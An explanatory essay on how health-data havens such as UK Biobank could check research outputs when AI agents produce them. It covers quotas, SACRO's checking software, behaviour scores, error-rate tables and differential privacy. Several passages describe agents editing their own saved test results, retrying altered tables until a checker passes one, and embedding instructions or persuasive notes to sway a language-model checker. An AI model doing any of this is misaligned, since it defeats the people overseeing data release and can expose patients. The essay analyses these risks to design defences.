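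Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that on 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had confirmed the platform met security requirements. UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies. The most recent sign of progress is the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), an invitation to a meeting on 16 December about the "staged reopening" and what researchers can take off the platform. Neither Caixin nor the university reports that manual checks have begun.

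UK Biobank's plan separates analysis from release. Researchers can resume work before anyone is available to check their results, but they can't take results out or publish them until the checks start. Results will pile up in the meantime, and faster if researchers use agents. If one in ten of the 28,582 researchers asked for a single output on the first day of manual checks, the checkers would receive about 2,860 requests. A team of four would need 40 working days to clear them.

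### Limiting what reaches the checkers

Havens can reduce the load on checkers by admitting fewer projects. UK Biobank has paused applications for new research and aims to resume them in late 2026. But this turns away a researcher who wants one table as well as one who wants a thousand. Havens could instead limit outputs or charge for them.

A fee would make researchers pay for the staff time they use. If a checker costs the haven £30 an hour, a 20-minute check costs £10. The epidemiologist would pay £400 to release forty tables and £40,000 to release four thousand, so she would reconsider releasing four thousand. The fee might not deter a drug company, while a doctoral student might struggle to pay for even forty. Fees would also take time to shorten the queue, because the haven would have to use the money to recruit and train checkers. Giving every project a free allowance and charging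 only for outputs above it would be fairer than charging for every output.

A quota limits the queue directly. The four checkers can clear 360 outputs in a five-day week, or 18 for each of the 20 researchers. A limit of 15 would leave some time for staff absences and corrected tables. The quota should apply to the project, so a researcher can't get a bigger share by running more agents. It should count outputs rather than requests, and limit the size of each one, or an agent could combine forty tables into a single file. A quota also reduces the number of comparisons, since 15 outputs make only 105 pairs.

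The main drawback of output quotas is that they could make selective reporting worse, because a researcher with a tight quota might release her best result and leave out the checks that cast doubt on it. Havens could reduce this risk by letting her put the main estimate from each of 100 regressions into one table that counts as a single output, although staff would still need to do the formal checks on each regression. She should also be able to save unused allowance, because most studies produce their tables near the end.

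Human sign-off would partly restore the limit that researchers' own pace used to set. The supervising researcher would have to read each output and confirm that it was necessary and safe before it joined the queue. At ten minutes each, 30 outputs would take her five hours, so sending that many every day would leave her little time for other work. She would also catch some mistakes before they reached a checker. A remote agent, though, would need her sign-off on every intermediate result, and those interruptions would remove much of the reason for using one.

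A researcher could sign off every output without looking, and a written statement would prove little, since her agent could draft it. Staff could occasionally call her and ask her to explain a table picked at random. They could also use the figure that SACRO recommends collecting to spot projects whose outputs the first checker keeps stopping, and cut those projects' quotas until the outputs improve. A quota combined with sign-off seems the best place to start, because it needs no new technology and gives the researcher a reason to choose carefully which outputs to submit.

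Havens can also use their checkers' time better by sorting outputs by familiarity. Alves and Ritchie (2020), whom SACRO cites, borrowed a scheme from operations management in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*. Runners are routine outputs that arrive constantly, and repeaters arrive regularly but less often. Strangers are rare, and aliens are unlike anything staff have seen before. Checkers can pass runners quickly under simple rules and focus on the strangers and aliens.

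If 90% of the 600 daily outputs were familiar and took five staff-minutes each, while the rest took an hour each, the haven would need 18 checkers instead of 34, which is still far more than four. Even if the familiar outputs took no time, the 60 unfamiliar ones would need ten checkers.

Havens could make more outputs familiar to checkers by requiring agents to use standard templates, with fixed age bands and the number of patients behind every figure. But a template would also make a long series of nearly identical tables look routine, and such tables could expose a patient through differencing. Checkers should therefore take a table out of the fast queue if it closely resembles one the same project has already released.

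## Automated output checking

Four checkers could not read 600 outputs a day, even if their haven sorted the outputs by familiarity, so software would have to do part of the checking. The software could advise the checkers or release the clearest cases without them. Another method adds random error to every answer so that nobody has to check each one.

### Checks that run during the analysis

SACRO's software tests each result while the researcher is still working on it. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that wraps around the commands researchers already use in Python, R and Stata. The epidemiologist would use it to check her table of falls.

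1. She builds the table in the usual way. When she is happy with it, she repeats the command with the prefix "acro".
2. The software makes the same table and runs the haven's tests on it, such as the minimum number of people behind each cell. The haven sets the thresholds in a settings file and can vary them between datasets.
3. She immediately sees the table with a result of pass, fail or review, and the reasons. If the cell with two men fails, she can have the software hide or round small numbers, choose wider age bands, or write a case for an exception.
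4. She deletes the outputs she doesn't need, and the software saves the rest with the commands and test results.
5. A checker opens the saved file in a viewer that shows each output beside its problems, and records a decision.

For a regression, the usual test is that the number of observations, $N$, exceeds the number of estimated coefficients, $K$, by a minimum margin, typically 10:

$$N - K \geq 10.$$

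If a researcher fitted an equation with 12 coefficients to data from 12 patients, the equation could reproduce every patient's result exactly. A reader who knew a patient's other details could then work out that patient's result.

Writing a separate test for every statistic would be impossible, so the SACRO team sorted statistics into 14 groups according to their risks. For example, pie charts, histograms and scatter plots count as frequency tables. Two groups, linked tables and cluster analyses, still have no agreed classification.

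A pass means that an output has passed the minimum tests that staff would otherwise have run by hand. It does not certify that the output is safe, and a person still makes the decision. SACRO's consensus statement describes the software as "an extra pair of eyes", though it lets havens use fewer human checkers for low-risk outputs.

This design would help with agents too. A resident agent could run the tests over the weekend and merge the small cells before the epidemiologist saw the tables. But the agent could use the ordinary command without the prefix, or edit the saved test results, because both happen in its own workspace. The haven should therefore rerun the agent's final code itself and give checkers those results.

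The software also doesn't check for differencing. Preen and colleagues say this is because havens seldom have clear rules for comparing outputs, and because the software examines each result as the researcher makes it, without looking up earlier ones. Statistical offices have programs that protect sets of related tables, but someone has to describe every table to the program first. That effort is worthwhile for an office that publishes the same tables every year, but rarely for a researcher.

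A haven could fill this gap by recording which patients are behind each released table. A computer that compared 10,000 combinations of tables a second would get through the 1,999,000 pairs from 2,000 outputs in under four minutes, and the 1.3 billion sets of three in about a day and a half. Comparing individual cells would take longer, but software should still do this much better than people.

### What the trials tested

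Five UK havens (OpenSAFELY and four in Scotland) gave the SACRO team detailed feedback. They also tested whether they could install the software, because havens disagree about how risky it is to let users run Python. Staff acted as researchers and used the software to analyse open datasets. Organisations now deploying it include Public Health Scotland, the SAIL Databank and the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which holds GP records.

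These trials are good evidence that havens can use the software, but they don't measure how many disclosive outputs it misses. SACRO's consensus principles call for robust testing in havens across the UK, on varied data, before anyone adopts such a system, and for havens to then monitor the error rates of both their people and their machines. Members of the public whom the project consulted liked the idea of less human error, but wanted havens to manage the risk of having fewer human checkers.

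The principles don't require AI. SACRO's tests are fixed rules that a person can read, so staff can find out exactly why an output failed.

### UK Biobank's decision engine

UK Biobank wants software to make more of the decisions, and its tender describes a "decision engine" with two parts. The Data Trust Engine searches an outgoing file for sensitive information, using readable rules and adjustable thresholds, and scores how disclosive the file is. The Researcher Behaviour Engine scores the researcher's credibility from their record on UK Biobank's systems. Each file gets a rating of red (fail), amber (unclear) or green (pass).

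The tender is ambiguous about how much the researcher's score matters. In one place, the score determines how staff review amber files. In another, it combines with the file's score to set the file's colour. Under the second arrangement, a trusted researcher might get a green rating for a file that would be amber from anyone else.

UK Biobank chose the Belfast company Kainos Software from 11 bids on 22 May, according to the Cabinet Office's procurement record (2026). On 28 August, UK Biobank published a contract details notice, which buyers issue after signing. It bought the screens and workflow separately, and the award notice for *"Airlock" Output Checking System UI and Workflow Development Partner* (2026) appeared on 6 July.

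These notices confirm that UK Biobank has bought the system, but not that the system works. UK Biobank first aimed to have automated checks in place around the end of 2026, but its later dates run into 2027. It has a strong reason to finish, because it told suppliers in an earlier notice, *Output Checking System (formerly badged Airlock Software) for Research Analysis Platform*, that it might need the system to get NHS certification as a haven and keep receiving linked health records.

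### A behaviour score for an agent

If an agent works through the epidemiologist's account, it benefits from the score she earned through years of careful work. The same could have happened in the UK Biobank leak, which reportedly involved borrowed logins. A sudden change in an account's behaviour might have lowered the score, but only if the engine detected it before the export.

Suppose staff stopped reading amber files from highly rated researchers. If 1% of 500 such files were disclosive, five would be released. If those researchers then handed the work to agents, and 5% of 500 amber files from the agents were disclosive, 25 would be released before the researchers' ratings reflected the higher rate.

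An agent could have its own score, tied to the model's version and its instructions. It would build a record much faster than a person would, because every project that used it would add to the same record. But the record would have to start again with each update, for the same reason that the haven's approval of the model should lapse. The haven would also have to lower the score for every copy if one made a serious mistake, since the others probably have the same fault.

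It is safest to use a researcher's score only to add scrutiny. A green file could go to a human checker if the researcher has a poor record, but an amber file should never be changed to green because the record is good. This would save less staff time than UK Biobank may be hoping for, but a researcher's good reputation would no longer make it easier for an agent's mistakes to be released.

### What a good automatic checker would miss

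Suppose a haven gets 10,000 release requests with one output each, and 1% of the outputs are disclosive. Its software detects 95% of the disclosive outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Disclosive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for people to read | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Passed by the software | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

The software sends 590 outputs to human checkers and passes the other 9,410, five of which are disclosive. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to the outputs it passes. The next table assumes, as before, that each checker independently misses one disclosive output in ten and that each reading takes ten minutes.

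| Arrangement | Staff readings per 10,000 outputs | Disclosive outputs released | Checkers needed for 600 outputs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people read everything | 20,000 | 1 | 34 |
| Two people read flagged outputs, and one reads the rest | 10,590 | 1 or 2 | 18 |
| Two people read flagged outputs, and nobody reads the rest | 1,180 | 6 | 2 |

With the last arrangement, a haven with four checkers could easily handle 600 outputs a day. But over a year of 250 working days it would release about 89 disclosive outputs, compared with 15 if two people read every output. To keep the total to 30, the software would have to detect about 99% of disclosive outputs. Having one person read whatever the software passes is much safer and still nearly halves the work.

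False alarms are also a problem, because only 95 of the 590 flagged outputs (16%) are disclosive. If agents learned to make their tables safer, so that only 0.1% of outputs were disclosive, checkers would see more than fifty false alarms for each correct flag. They might start approving flagged outputs without reading them properly.

All of these rates are made up, and no haven appears to have published real ones for an automatic checker. Measuring them is hard because, with five disclosive outputs among 9,410 passes, staff would have to reread about 1,900 passes to expect to find one.

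A better method would be to plant test outputs that staff know are disclosive. If the software missed 15 of 300 planted outputs, the haven could be fairly confident that its miss rate for outputs like those was between 3% and 8%. Human checkers could review the same files, which would give the haven the comparison that SACRO's principles call for. Staff should build the test outputs from synthetic records in case one gets out, and include mistakes that agents are likely to make, such as counting admissions instead of patients.

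### Can rules replace a checker's judgement?

Critics of full automation argue that a fixed rule can't account for context. Preen and colleagues make this point about zeros in tables, which can be harmless but can also reveal something about a whole group. SACRO's consensus statement concludes that removing human oversight is "neither feasible nor desirable".

Some systems already work without human checkers. DataSHIELD lets researchers analyse data remotely through a restricted set of commands, without seeing the records. A remote agent could use such a system without waiting days for each answer. But Preen and colleagues point out that DataSHIELD allows some results that havens normally stop, including the highest and lowest values in a group. A highest age of 104, for example, is the age of a real patient. A mistake in a fixed rule also affects every request the rule covers.

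UK Biobank replied in its tender that manual checks aren't failsafe either, and can't cope with its number of users. This is convincing for large files, because nobody can read a million rows of genetic results and notice that some are participants' records, whereas software can compare every row with the original data. The software would have to compare the values themselves, because UK Biobank believes the people behind the leak altered the records before exporting them. It should also reject files it can't read, such as encrypted ones.

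The reply is much weaker for ordinary tables. Human error is a reason to measure and improve manual checking, but it doesn't show that software would make fewer mistakes. A person can read a table of falls in minutes, and may realise that all 30 residents of one care home appear in it. Preen and colleagues' arrangement, where software does the routine tests and people handle the difficult cases, seems better for such tables until somebody has measured both error rates.

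Automatic checks also make it easier to try again. A researcher whose table fails will probably merge some categories and resubmit it. An agent with instructions to get the table released could try hundreds of versions. If each altered version of a disclosive file had a separate 5% chance of passing, one would more likely than not get through within 14 attempts:

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51.$$

An agent could expose someone without intending any harm. It might shift the boundaries of an age band until every cell contained exactly ten people, and produce overlapping tables that identify someone by subtraction. Havens should still explain why an output failed, because the reasons help honest users fix the output. But staff should see how many attempts came before a pass, and a person should review any output that needed many attempts.

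### Language models as checkers

Fixed rules work well on numbers but badly on prose, code comments and agents' summaries. A language model can read all of these. It could detect that "all but two of the patients recovered" describes a group of two, or that a code comment contains a patient's name.

Companies have started to sell AI for checking outputs. Lifebit (2026), a supplier of software for biomedical data, announced that UK public bodies could buy its "AI-Automated Airlock" through a government purchasing scheme. It called the product the only AI-powered system of its kind in the world. No published test appears to show how many disclosive outputs this product, or any language model, would catch.

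The closest evidence comes from other tasks and is mixed. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments caught nearly every cheat, but it had only one faulty test to look for. The older models that Ang and colleagues tested were poor at spotting queries that broke a simple rule. A haven should therefore test a model on planted outputs before relying on it, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

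Using one model to check another raises a further problem, because the two may make the same mistakes. If each misses a proportion $p$ of disclosive outputs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the proportion that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

Suppose two models check the same outputs and each misses 10% of the disclosive ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss one disclosive output in 100. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, they will both miss five or six. If they always fail on the same outputs, they will both miss ten, so the second model adds nothing.

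If the agent and the checker are copies of the same model, they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. For example, if the agent mistakes 12 admissions for 12 patients, a checker that makes the same assumption will see nothing wrong with the table. Models from different developers might share fewer mistakes, but they learned from much of the same public text. A simple program that counts the patients behind each cell would be a better second check, because it fails for different reasons.

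*Trust without safeguards* describes mature governance as separating access to data from its release, with an independent review in between. If a haven used the same model to write and approve its tables, the review would be formally separate but have very little independence.

The text a checking model reads can also mislead it. An agent's note might persuade it that a small cell is harmless, much as the models' explanations persuaded some of Anthropic's monitors. The output could even contain instructions to approve the output. The haven should give the model the output and the patient counts, but not the agent's explanation. It should also run the model on its own machines, since sending an unchecked table to a cloud model would release the table before approval.

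For now, a language model should be able to hold an output for human review but not release one. If it misses something, the human checkers can still find it, provided they don't treat the absence of a flag as approval.

### Adding noise to every answer

Differential privacy limits how much any single patient's record can affect what a haven publishes, so nobody has to guess which answers might expose someone. The haven adds a measured amount of random error, called noise, to each answer before releasing it.

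Imagine two versions of a dataset, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one includes an extra patient. A program $M$ that answers questions about the data is differentially private if, for every set of possible answers $S$ and whichever version comes first,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

A smaller value of $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives stronger protection. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including a patient in the data can make any answer at most about 11% more likely. The answer therefore reveals very little about whether she is in the data or what her record contains.

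For a count of patients, the usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero) with a scale of $1/\varepsilon$. The published count is then within $3/\varepsilon$ of the true count about 95% of the time, or within 3 patients for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 30 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

This protects against differencing. In the study of the rare liver disease, subtracting a table of 13 patients from one of 14 exposed one person. If each count could be wrong by up to 30, the subtraction would reveal almost nothing. It also protects the patient if the reader already knows a lot about them from a newspaper, which no fixed minimum count can ensure.

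### How the budget runs out

Noise would give little protection if an agent could ask the same question repeatedly and average the answers. Differential privacy therefore counts every release against a budget:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_n.$$

Ten releases at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ use a budget of 1. The haven's software can track this total automatically and block further queries once the budget is used up. A table of patients by age band counts as one release if each patient appears in only one cell. Counts of admissions need more noise because one patient may have several admissions. The haven would have to cap the number counted per patient, and a cap of five would require five times as much noise.

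The more questions share the budget, the less accurate each answer becomes.

| Separate counts sharing a budget of 1 | $\varepsilon$ for each | 95% of answers are within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 patients |
| 10 | 0.1 | 30 patients |
| 30 | 0.033 | 90 patients |
| 300 | 0.0033 | 900 patients |

More advanced accounting reduces the total budget used by a long series of questions. If the haven accepts an extra chance of about one in a million that the guarantee fails, 300 releases at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ use a budget of about 12 instead of 30, which is still large.

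The noise matters more in smaller studies. Suppose 600 of 10,000 patients on the blood-pressure drug fell, compared with 500 of 10,000 who did not take it. The difference of 100 has a standard error (its typical random error) of about 32 from chance alone. Noise at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ raises this to about 38, so the epidemiologist could still detect the difference. In a study a tenth of the size, the difference would be 10, and the noise would raise its standard error from about 10 to 22, making an already inconclusive result useless.

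### Where noise would help with agents

Differential privacy suits remote agents best, because they need many answers quickly and don't see the records. The guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or a human checker's alertness. A remote agent that needed 30 counts could have them in minutes instead of days. If the counts shared a privacy budget of 1, each would be within about 90 patients of the truth. That error would hardly affect a national count of 40,000 falls, but it would make a small rural district's count useless.

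The noise would also make debugging harder. If the agent chose the wrong prescription codes and its query found nobody, the haven might return a count of 60. The agent could mistake this for a small group of patients and carry on. It would do better to fix most of its errors on synthetic data first, then use a larger share of the budget to confirm that the main groups are the right size.

The guarantee is much less useful for resident agents. They read the real records, so their choice of table, their code and their written summaries can all reveal information without added noise. Any exact table the epidemiologist releases for her paper also falls outside the guarantee, so staff would have to check it as usual.

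Differential privacy does not protect people from facts about their group. If 30 residents of a care home took a drug and all of them fell, a count released with $\varepsilon = 1$ would probably still show that nearly all of them had fallen. Leaving out one resident's record would hardly change the result, so differential privacy allows the release even though a neighbour would learn something about her. The haven would still need a rule against publishing results for groups that small.

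The haven would also have to decide how to allocate the budget. If 20 projects used the same patients' records and each had a budget of 1, together they could use 20. The limit in the definition would then be $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which is too high to offer any real protection. A single budget shared by all the projects would keep the guarantee meaningful, but one busy agent could use it up in an afternoon. The budget would not renew afterwards, because the answers already released would still be public.
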